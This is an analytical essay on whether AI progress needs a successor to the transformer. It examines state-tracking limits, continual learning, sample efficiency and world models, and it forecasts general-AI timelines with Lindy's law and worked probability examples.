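Evidence from companies is similarly uneven. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, and that they succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running models. Staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the agents improved. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard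 Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that score highest on its capabilities index.

In a stricter kind of test, a question counts as solved only if the model gets it right on every attempt. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy on a single attempt was therefore at least 62.5%, and could have been as high as about 91%, since 0.91 to the fifth power is roughly 0.625. Even at 91%, someone would have to check its work wherever one wrong figure would cause serious problems. However, models only partly lack reliability, and they have been improving at it.

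### Physical and spatial understanding

GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for visual processing, all for perceiving and generating images. It scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating or folding shapes, and on scanning a complex picture quickly. It also scored only 1 out of 4 for visual working memory. One task in that category is keeping track of a room's layout, such as whether the refrigerator is on the left when facing the window.

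ARC-AGI-3 offers some newer evidence against a general spatial weakness. Its games include mazes and moving parts, and Astra kept track of positions and directions in them. But the games are simplified worlds with exact rules, so they don't test whether a model can tell from a video that a stack of plates is about to fall.

Some machines do handle the physical world. Waymo's cars drive in real traffic, and *Transformer* describes a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 model that could move specific objects on command without having seen them before. But these systems are specialised, and neither could write a legal brief. A general AI would need to combine physical skill with all the other components of intelligence.

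How much physical ability a general AI needs depends on the definition. The definition from Hendrycks's team includes spatial reasoning but excludes motor skills, so a system could score 100% without being able to pick up a cup. Under a definition based on work, the same system would fall short because it couldn't do a plumber's job.

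## Would the missing components require a new architecture?

Most of the missing components probably wouldn't require a new architecture. During 2026, models became far better at learning the rules of unfamiliar games and somewhat more reliable on long tasks, and no company published an architectural change as large as the transformer in that time. A new design seems most likely to help with continual learning, though the main proposals add to the transformer rather than replace it. Nobody has established why models need so much more data than people do.

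The architecture is to blame for a gap if the same network couldn't close it with any training method or any surrounding software. On present evidence, the five gaps compare as follows:

| Gap | Role of the architecture | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new rules | Small | Software that discards the model's reasoning between moves |
| Reliability over long tasks | Some, because each token gets a limited number of computing steps | Training on tasks that are tidier than real work |
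| Continual learning | Probably large | No stable method for updating parameters after release |
| Sample efficiency | Unknown | The training objective, the network's size and a lack of innate knowledge |
| Physical understanding | Probably small | Training mostly on text, and on predicting raw data |

### Tracking a changing state

The strongest case against the transformer comes from mathematics. A transformer runs every text through the same number of layers before it produces the next token, whether the text has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that this limits what the model can compute, assuming that the number of bits of precision inside the model grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. Under that assumption, a circuit of logic gates can imitate the transformer, with a depth that stays fixed as the text gets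 longer and a number of gates that grows only polynomially. The circuit can include gates that output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. Complexity theorists call the set of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

Some simple tasks seem to lie outside TC⁰. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of five balls that keep changing places:

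| Instruction | Order of the balls |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap places 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

A person does this by updating the order after each swap. A transformer that worked the same way would need at least one layer per swap, but it can use fewer layers by combining neighbouring swaps. It merges swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement and, at the same time, swaps 3 and 4 into another. In the next round it merges those two results. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out of layers if the list keeps growing.

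Nobody has proved that a cleverer shortcut is impossible. But the ball problem is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, so a shortcut would make TC⁰ equal to NC¹, and most theorists believe the two classes are different. Merrill and colleagues show that the ball problem is hidden in more familiar tasks, such as following a chess game when the text gives only the start and end square of each move, or working out what a piece of Python code does.

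Large models are far from the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that 32 layers are enough to track a state exactly over 107 symbols, and 80 layers over about 440,000, so every four extra layers double the number of symbols. At this rate, an ordinary transformer with 61 layers, the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could track a state over about 16,000 symbols. These figures guarantee only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. But when the two researchers trained transformers on hard problems of this kind, the depth needed closely matched the theory.

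### How a chain of thought gets around the limit

The proof covers a model that answers immediately. If the model can write the order of the balls after each swap, then each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, which takes a fixed amount of work. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such intermediate text adds, under some technical assumptions about the network:

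| Intermediate tokens for a text of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any task that involves tracking a fixed set of possible states |
| A polynomial in n | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The third row includes the five-ball problem, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches the same result. A reasoning model is therefore not subject to the original limit, even if its network is a plain transformer.

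The drawback is that tracking 16,000 swaps this way takes 16,000 written updates, one after another, whereas merging them inside the network takes 14 rounds. Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, regards long chains of thought as a patch for a network that is too shallow, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with him.

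In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) of Google DeepMind take this further. They argue that a transformer has to store each new state in a higher layer than the state it came from, so it eventually runs out of layers. Even before that, the lower layers can't use what the higher ones have computed. Their best example is a story about a man who takes his fishing pole to "the bank". In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the deep layers interpreted "bank" as a river bank. The shallow layers didn't have that interpretation when they processed later words, and the model could then answer a question about cash machines as if the man had gone to a financial institution. People settle the meaning of such a word without noticing, and Mozer's team consider it a "cop out" to make a model write the meaning down.

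Another of their examples is weaker evidence. They asked Gemini 3 to think of a number from 1 to 100. In its thinking mode, it chose 42 in its private reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. The number was in text the model could read, and copying from earlier text is what attention does best. So a shortage of layers probably doesn't explain the failure, and better training might well fix it. The researchers note that developers may already have trained other models to avoid it.

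### What trained models actually learn

The theorems concern what some setting of the parameters could do, not what training finds. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on rearrangement problems and then examined their internal activity. They found no model that simulated the swaps one at a time. Some models learned the efficient method of merging neighbours. Others began with a shortcut, checking whether the number of swaps was even or odd. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders, and the models then merged neighbours to choose among the rest.

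Models that used the shortcut were sometimes much worse on long sequences. Which method a model learned was largely chance, but Li and colleagues could push it towards either one by training it on an extra task first. The same architecture can therefore be robust or brittle depending on how it was trained. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) similarly finds that a transformer learns a general method for telling whether two points in a network are connected only if it is trained on the right data.

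The theoretical results also depend on how researchers describe a transformer. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out that numerical precision, the form of attention and the treatment of normalisation can all change the results considerably. The basic finding about fixed depth holds under fairly realistic assumptions, but it doesn't establish an exact limit for a commercial model.

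### Would recurrence fix it?

A simple recurrent network can track the five balls with a single layer, but Mamba and S4 can't, even though they also carry a state from token to token. Merrill and colleagues proved that these state-space models have nearly the same limit as transformers, and in their experiments neither state-space models nor transformers learned the task with a fixed number of layers. Mamba's update rule is too simple. When the researchers let each token determine a full matrix that transforms the state, one layer was enough.

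The linear layers in current hybrid models come close to having this ability. In Gated DeltaNet, if the fading factor is 1 and the new value is zero, the update reduces to

$$S_t=(I-\beta kk^{\top})S_{t-1}$$

Suppose the state is the pair of numbers (5, 9) and the key is k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the update replaces both numbers with their average, 7. With β = 2, it swaps them, giving (9, 5). Designers normally keep β between 0 and 1, so the layer can blend the two numbers but not swap them. Allowing larger values of β is a small change to the formula.

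In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that fast training might bring this kind of weakness with it, since any network as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. The trade-off may be smaller than that implies, because linear layers that avoid this weakness could still train in parallel. Mozer and colleagues propose going further by feeding information from deep layers back to shallow ones, which does require slower, step-by-step training. They also argue that looped models, which run the same layers several times, only postpone the problem.

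Better state tracking would therefore let models do some reasoning with less computation, and probably more reliably. But it seems unlikely to be the missing component of general AI, because models can already do the same computations with a chain of thought.

### Why models don't keep learning

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so every session starts from the same point. One remedy is to keep training the model on whatever it encounters, but this tends to damage what it learned earlier.

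A network with two parameters shows why. Suppose it computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and has learned w = (1, 1), so it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). It must now learn to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on the new example changes only the first parameter, because the second input is zero, and ends at w = (3, 1). The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 4. Training on both examples would have found the parameters (3, −1), which give both correct answers.

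Training a model on new material can make it lose skills it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is harder to avoid in a large model, where each parameter contributes to many skills and nobody knows exactly which old examples to repeat in training to preserve them all.

| Method | What changes after release | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context and notes | The text the model reads | As long as someone keeps the notes | Includes only what the notes record |
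| Repeated fine-tuning | The parameters | Permanently | Forgetting |
| Test-time training | Some of the parameters | One problem | Extra computation for each use |
| Titans | A small memory network | One text | Tests only in small models |
| Nested Learning | Blocks that update at different speeds | Varies by block | Tests only in small models |

Notes avoid forgetting because they don't change the model's parameters. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI and co-founded Core Automation with Anil, doesn't think notes are enough. 机器之心 reports that he gives the example of a programming assistant that has to condense its context after a while. If a model can remember only the last few dozen minutes, he says, it isn't really learning over the long term.

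Fine-tuning can work if the developer mixes in enough old data, but every update then takes a lot of compute. More selective updates also help. In 2025, researchers at Meta and their collaborators taught a model new facts and tested it on general-knowledge questions that it had previously done well on. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. When they updated only the few entries in a large memory table that the model used most for the new facts, the score fell by 11%. The table is a modest change to the architecture, and some of the largest open models of 2026 already contain broadly similar lookup tables.

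Whatever its architecture, a model that learns permanently from one company's accounts could reveal the company's secrets to others unless the provider keeps a separate set of parameters for that company.

Test-time training temporarily updates a model's parameters for a single problem. In 2024, researchers at MIT tried it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. For each puzzle, they made extra training examples from the demonstration pairs and briefly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The model solved 53% of the public validation puzzles, and accuracy was up to six times that of fine-tuned models without this step. This is a large gain from an ordinary transformer, but the updates are discarded after each puzzle, so the model retains nothing for the next one.

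### Titans and Nested Learning

Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, builds the updating into the network. Next to its attention layers it has a small neural network, the memory, which continues to train while the model reads. For each token, the memory tries to predict the value v from the key k. Its parameters M then change according to

$$G_t=\eta_t G_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2,\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+G_t$$

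The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters increases the error fastest. A surprising token produces a large error and so a large change. The factor η carries some of that change to the following tokens, θ sets the size of each step, and α makes the memory fade. If the memory is a single matrix and η is zero, the rule is almost the same as Gated DeltaNet's, so Titans extends an idea that large hybrid models already use.

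The Google team trained versions of Titans with up to 760 million parameters. They reported that these outperformed transformers and recurrent models of similar size, and retrieved information accurately from texts of more than 2 million tokens. But the memory resets with each text, so Titans is mainly an improvement in handling long texts, and lasting learning would need something more.

Nested Learning, which several of the same researchers presented in November 2025, is meant to supply it. The paper treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. An attention layer responds to each token immediately, while an ordinary feed-forward layer never changes after training. The paper's model, Hope, adds blocks that update at intervals between these extremes. A fast block can pick up a new fact within a page, and a slow one changes only after much more text, which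 should protect older knowledge.

The largest version of Hope in the original experiments had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer or Titans of the same size and did better on common-sense questions. Training took about 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual approximation of six per parameter per token, which is about 1/750 of the compute used for Chinchilla in 2022. The results show that such a design can work as a language model, but not that it can learn a job over several months.

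Tworek similarly wants to build the ability to learn into the architecture, so that the model decides which experiences to keep and how to connect them with what it knows. 机器之心 reports that he and Anil don't think the transformer has to be discarded completely. A fair test of whether continual learning needs a new architecture would be to give an ordinary transformer a separate set of parameters for one workplace, update them every night with a mix of new and old data, and see whether it keeps improving for a year. If it did, the missing piece would be a training method and a lot of engineering.

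### Why do models need so much data?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that developers have made much progress on sample efficiency. Like Beren Millidge, he attributes much of AI's progress to more and better data, and he counts reinforcement learning as a way of producing that data.

Patel estimates a far larger gap between models and people than the 5,000-fold one for Chinchilla, because leading models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person encounters about 200 million before adulthood. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, though with 10 trillion tokens the ratio would be 50,000. Individual skills also take a great deal of data. Companies hire hundreds of experts to demonstrate and grade a single type of work, such as turning old documents into polished Word files, and reinforcement learning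 may have the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

Larger networks do learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, compared with perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. The scaling law for language models gives an idea of how much this could help. Chinchilla has a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075. An infinitely large network would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty of 0.156. It would then need less data by a factor of

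$$\left(\frac{0.156}{0.075}\right)^{1/0.3658}\approx 7.4$$

That reduces Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to about 190 billion, still nearly a thousand times as many as a person takes in. Patel, who used the original version of the formula, gets a factor of about 10 and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. His argument is persuasive about size, if the formula holds so far outside the range of the experiments. But the formula describes one combination of architecture and training method, so we can't tell from it which of the two would have to change.

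### Is the comparison with people fair?

Evolution might have given people a head start that the token count leaves out. Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain the equivalent of a trained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. At two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs, the genome would be even smaller, at less than 1 gigabyte. He thinks evolution more plausibly supplied good settings for learning and good goals to learn from. If so, the human advantage lies at least partly in something like a training method.

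Innate or early knowledge can still matter a lot without taking up much space. In a 2018 experiment, researchers at Berkeley changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, enemies or keys. People took more than 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with under 2 minutes for the original. Much of their speed in the original had come from what they already knew about objects, and a network that starts from nothing has to learn all of that from its training data.

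People also take in far more than words through sight and hearing. Patel estimates that counting this information would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He doesn't think it explains the gap, because people born blind or deaf receive much less of it and are just as intelligent. This is a strong reply, although it doesn't establish how much touch and movement contribute.

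Changing the training method closes some of the gap. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system for playing Atari games, learns a model of each game and practises inside it. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it scored above the human benchmark on average across 26 games, though it still did badly at some that required long exploration. Language models don't usually train this way, partly because nobody has a model of the whole world accurate enough to practise in. Practising inside a model also takes a lot of computation, even though it reduces the data needed.

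Poor sample efficiency may also matter less than it seems. Most office work consists of common tasks, and Patel accepts that companies can collect data for those. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would be unemployable, but an AI system has to do it only once and can then use what it learned in billions of sessions. Patel still expects the weakness to matter in jobs that constantly produce unfamiliar problems, including software engineering. He would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote.

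A reader replying on Dwarkesh Patel's site goes further and calls the focus on sample efficiency and continual learning a mistake, comparing it to working only on your weaknesses and neglecting your strengths. That is a good argument about which products to build, but it is less convincing about general AI, which by most definitions can't have such a large weakness.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that AI systems that learn inefficiently could help invent one that learns efficiently. AI companies have plenty of data about their own research, so they could first train systems to do that research, then have them search for a better learning algorithm. Such an algorithm would probably work outside AI research too, because learning methods transfer much better than trained networks. The AlphaZero method, for example, worked for both chess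 and Go, although a network trained on chess is useless at Go. The weak point is the first step, because Forethought considers it plausible that a shortage of data will delay the automation of AI research.

### JEPA and world models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models learn from the wrong kind of prediction. A model of the world should let a system predict the results of its actions, and he believes that predicting every word or pixel is a poor way to learn one. In a video of a tree on a windy day, for example, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a system that tries wastes capacity on details that don't matter.

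His alternative is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. An encoder turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for the hidden part, y. A predictor then tries to get from the first list to the second, so training reduces

$$\lVert P(E(x))-\bar{E}(y)\rVert$$

where E and Ē are the encoders and P is the predictor. The error is measured between the summaries, so the encoders are free to leave out the leaves. They could also cheat by giving the same summary for everything, which would make the error zero. To prevent this, Meta's video versions use a slowly changing copy of E as the second encoder and don't train it directly.

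Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then trained an added predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, the system encodes a picture of the current scene and one of the goal. It predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the one that should bring it closest to the goal, and repeats the process. Robot arms in two laboratories could pick up and place unfamiliar objects this way, although none of the training data came from those laboratories. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80%.

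The results are impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were short and simple. Meta published three new tests of physical reasoning at the same time. People scored 85% to 95% on them, and all the leading models, including V-JEPA 2, scored well below that.

Despite its name, JEPA is mostly a different training objective. The encoders and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are transformers. If LeCun is right, language models are missing something important, but the transformer could still be part of the solution. Google DeepMind is also working on world models but has taken the opposite approach to prediction. In early 2025 it announced plans for huge generative models that simulate the world, according to the publication Transformer. Neither approach has yet produced a system with both physical understanding and the general abilities of a leading language model.

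### What prominent researchers think

LeCun says, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." His company, AMI Labs, is building world models that take actions into account. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The publication Transformer quotes both men. Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. That could as easily be a fault of the training method as of the architecture.

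Tworek previously held the opposite view. In 2024, he thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing component and that general AI might arrive in 2025. He now says that it made models better at tasks their developers had defined in advance, but that too little of this progress carried over to messy real-world problems.

Gary Marcus has argued for years that scaling won't lead to general AI and that the field needs new architectures. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he treats a 2026 remark by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as vindication. Altman told students he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find" with as large an advantage over transformers as transformers had over LSTMs, and suggested using AI to look for it. But in the passage Marcus quotes, Altman doesn't say that general AI depends on finding it.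 Someone can believe that a much better architecture exists and still think transformers are good enough to reach general AI.

Marcus also counts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who have lost faith in pure scaling, but Hassabis's own position is more mixed. In December 2025, he said that developers must push scaling as far as possible, because it would at least be a key component of general AI and could turn out to be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would also be needed.

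Others expect current methods to be enough, or nearly enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told an investor conference in March 2026, "We don't see a wall", as quoted in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, told Patel in 2025 that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work even if nobody improved them, provided companies collected enough of the right data. This claim is narrower than a prediction of general AI, since people would have to gather the data for each job.

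*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* claims that mathematicians have proved a ceiling for the transformer, and gives hallucination as one example. But the proof it mentions applies to any calibrated language model, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often things are true. A completely different architecture trained to make the same kind of predictions would have the same problem.

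Nearly all of these people lead or work for companies that depend on their being right, so a broader survey is useful. For a report in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Of those who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. This is good evidence that most researchers expected to need something new. However, they answered before most of the progress in reasoning models, and "current approaches" covers training methods as well as architectures. A respondent who wanted a better way to train transformers would have given the same answer as one who wanted to replace them.

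## How does a plateau change forecasts of when general AI arrives?

A plateau in architecture makes general AI somewhat less likely in the next few years but doesn't push the likely date back by decades. It most affects forecasts of general AI by 2027 or 2028, because a new design wouldn't have time to appear and spread by then. None of the main published forecasts includes a separate estimate of when such a design might arrive.

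### The argument in four steps

The case for long timelines goes like this:

1. The architecture of language models has barely improved since 2017.
2. General AI therefore needs another invention as large as the transformer.
3. Inventions of that size are rare, so the next one is decades away.
4. General AI is therefore decades away.

The first step is partly right, because refinements to the transformer have saved far less compute than the switch from LSTMs did. But transformer-based systems have improved faster since 2024 than they did before.

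The second step doesn't follow from the first, because a design can stay the same and still be good enough. Laboratories have a reason to keep the transformer for as long as more compute and better data improve it, whether or not it can eventually reach general AI. Nine years without a replacement are therefore only weak evidence that general AI needs one. Suppose someone gives the current architecture a 50% chance of being enough, and thinks such a long gap is twice as likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the 50% then falls to

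$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 2}\approx 33\%$$

If the gap is equally likely either way, the 50% doesn't change at all.

People can also have reasons unrelated to the transformer's age for believing that general AI needs an invention. The best one is that current models don't keep learning after training, and a new design may be the way to fix that. So the second step could be true even though the first doesn't support it. The fourth step follows from the second and third, so the remaining question is how long the next invention is likely to take.

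### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, grants the second step for the sake of argument but disputes the third. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

The reasoning starts from the assumption that today is a random moment in the gap between two big inventions. If a years have passed since the last one and t years remain, the share of the gap behind us is a/(a + t), and this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t years only if the share is below a/(a + t), which has a probability of a/(a + t). The chance that the invention arrives within t years is therefore

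$$P(t)=1-\frac{a}{a+t}=\frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so a = 9. Under the rule, the chance of an equally large invention is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. It reaches 75% only after 27 years, which leaves a 25% chance of an even longer wait.

Alexander's starting point depends on the sceptic. LeCun thinks deep learning may be enough, so for him the missing invention is comparable to the transformer. Marcus doesn't, so in his case it is as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010. The rule then gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to be enough think general AI is about three to five years away. Even a committed sceptic should therefore give general AI a real chance of arriving by the early 2030s.

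### Testing the rule

The result depends heavily on which past invention the count starts from. The table applies the rule, as of 2026, to the landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Last comparable invention | Years since | Median wait | Chance within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 2 years | 67% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 | 4 years | 50% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 31% |
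| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | 20% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 59 years | 6% |

If continual learning needs only a new training method, the first two rows are the best guide, because both inventions were training methods. If it needs a different kind of network, the third row is a better guide.

Using a single date also throws away most of the historical record. The rule is equivalent to assuming that inventions arrive at random, at a constant average rate that could be anything. With that assumption, we can use n inventions over a period of W years, counting the one at the start:

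$$P(t)=1-\left(\frac{W}{W+t}\right)^{n}$$

With one invention in nine years, this is the same rule as before, and it gives a 31% chance of another within four years. Counting both deep learning and the transformer over 16 years raises that to 36%. Adding the multi-layer network and going back to 1967 lowers it to 18%. These figures are close enough to 31% that the transformer row isn't an outlier, but the choice of period can still halve the estimate.

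Another weakness is that the median date gets later every year without an invention. In 2020, the rule would have put the next invention at 2023. In 2026 it gives 2035, and if nothing has happened by 2030 it will give 2043. The rule is reasonable for someone who knows only how long the wait has been, but researchers know much more, including which rivals they have tried and how those rivals scaled.

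A successor may also already exist, unrecognised. The transformer's full advantage appeared only with much more compute. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this may be typical, and that limits on compute could therefore keep researchers from discovering good designs as well as from using them. If a recent small experimental model is the next big step, the only remaining delay is the time it takes someone to scale it up.

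#### Harder discoveries and more researchers

The easiest inventions may already have been made, which would make the next one take longer. Alexander replies that successful fields attract more researchers, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he expects a shorter wait than the rule implies.

The effect could be large. Suppose research effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to do so. The field would then take a little over three years to match its total effort from the past nine, and the median wait would fall from nine years to about three.

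However, the record since 2017 doesn't support such a large correction. By Alexander's dates, the transformer came seven years after deep learning. In the nine years since, the field has had far more people and money, but nobody has published a comparable architecture. Either the next step is much harder, or few of those people were looking for it.

The second explanation has some merit. Alexander himself thinks leading laboratories won't risk new paradigms while the current one still turns more compute into better results. If so, the nine years are weaker evidence of how hard the invention is, because much of the field spent them improving transformers. But a serious search might not begin until scaling stops working, and the wait for the invention would start from that point.

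The rule also assumes that there is something to find, since its probability approaches 100% if we wait long enough. If the transformer is already close to the best possible design for predicting text, no invention of that kind can repeat its gain in efficiency. The assumption is safer for general AI. People learn continually and from little data, so some system with those abilities is possible, and Alexander notes that the human brain is itself a neural network. But this doesn't help predict when AI will have those abilities.

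#### From invention to use

The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Another five-year lag would remove most of the chance that general AI arrives soon. Alexander expects the next lag to be much shorter, because companies spent most of those five years scaling up and now have the computing power in place.

This is probably right about compute but too optimistic about the rest. A laboratory would also need to write efficient software for the new design, learn to train it stably and adapt its post-training. Even hybrids and sparse attention, which developers could add piece by piece, took a few years to reach the largest open models. But a new design might reuse much of an existing model's training, as a later version of LLaDA did. Two years is a plausible lag for a company eager to switch, but caution could make it longer.

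Alexander also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the waiting time. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already have, before progress resumes its old pace. If he is right, the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whatever happens to the architecture. His argument requires one of those proposals to be good enough. No published design comes close to a tenfold gain over a modern transformer, though an unpublished one might. If none does, a few months looks far too short.

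### A worked example for the end of 2032

These pieces let us estimate how much the plateau should change a forecast. The example uses invented probabilities, so only its structure matters. The end of 2032 is six years after the end of 2026.

Suppose that general AI has a 60% chance of arriving by then if the current architecture is enough. If it isn't enough, the world has to wait for an invention on the nine-year rule and then for two more years until companies can use it. The invention must therefore arrive within four years, which has a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. If s is the probability that the current architecture is enough, the overall chance is

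$$P=0.60\,s+0.31\,(1-s)$$

This gives about 45% at s = 50% and about 34% at s = 10%. Someone who goes from being undecided about the transformer to being almost sure that it can't reach general AI should therefore lower the forecast by about 12 percentage points, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance within six years.

The 31% is on the high side because it assumes that general AI is certain to follow two years after the invention. Yet the same example gives current methods only a 60% chance of leading to general AI in time, even if they need no invention. If the new design also has a 60% chance, the 31% falls to 18%.

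One invention may also not be enough, since continual learning and sample efficiency, for instance, could need separate advances. Under the same assumptions about random arrival, the chance of two such inventions both arriving within four years is (4/13)², or about 9%.

| What happens if the current architecture isn't enough | Chance by 2032 in that case | Overall, s = 90% | Overall, s = 50% | Overall, s = 10% |
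|---|---|---|---|---|
| One invention, then certain success | 31% | 57% | 45% | 34% |
| One invention, then a 60% chance | 18% | 56% | 39% | 23% |
| Two inventions, then certain success | 9% | 55% | 35% | 15% |

In the last row, losing confidence in the transformer lowers the forecast by 20 points, to about a one-in-seven chance. A sceptic defending long timelines should therefore argue that several things are missing, and the transformer's age is not evidence for that claim.

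The drop also depends on the assumed 60% chance that general AI arrives by 2032 if current methods are enough. Someone who puts that chance at 90% would go from 60% to 37% in the first row, a drop of about 24 points instead of 12. A plateau therefore lowers forecasts most for people who are otherwise very confident.

If general AI needs an invention, the nine-year rule and the two-year lag put the median date at the end of 2037, but they also leave a 29% chance that the invention won't be in use by the end of 2050. A plateau should therefore shift the median and widen the range of plausible dates.

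### What if compute growth slows?

A plateau could also delay general AI by making progress depend more on computing power. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, so if compute grew more slowly, measured algorithmic progress would slow too.

*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that growth in budgets will slow, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. If the models of about 2030 fall short of some crucial level of ability, the next stretch of scaling could take 20 to 25 years instead of about six, and general AI might be decades away. The essay attributes this possible delay to the supply of chips and data, not to the transformer's age.

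A rough calculation shows how scale dependence makes this worse. Effective compute is the compute a company uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, measured here against an LSTM. Training compute now grows about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the fitted curves from Gundlach's experiments imply that the transformer's advantage grows about 1.6-fold a year. The second and third rows assume that compute growth becomes 3.5 times slower.

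| Scenario | Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Time for tenfold effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 4.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.2 years |
| Slower compute, efficiency gains continue anyway | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Slower compute, efficiency gains depend on scale | 1.5-fold | 1.14-fold | 4.2 years |

New ideas partly make up for the slower growth in hardware in the second row, but not in the third, where overall progress slows by the same factor as compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore warn that energy constraints, chip supply or regulation could slow algorithmic progress substantially. They also say that many forecasts, such as the *AI 2027* scenario, wrongly assume efficiency will improve smoothly regardless of compute.

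The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and perhaps a little in 2026, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*. He says reinforcement learning had room to grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps another tenfold after that, but further increases would be far more expensive. He also thinks benchmark scores are now a weaker guide to skills on tasks without checkable answers.

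Scores up to November 2026 show no slowdown, but this is very weak evidence against a prediction about 2027. Ord also cautions that nobody knows whether new ideas for scaling will appear. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* emphasizes this possibility because developers have already found new approaches twice. It also argues that progress would continue without a new approach. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute still grows tenfold every 1.6 years.

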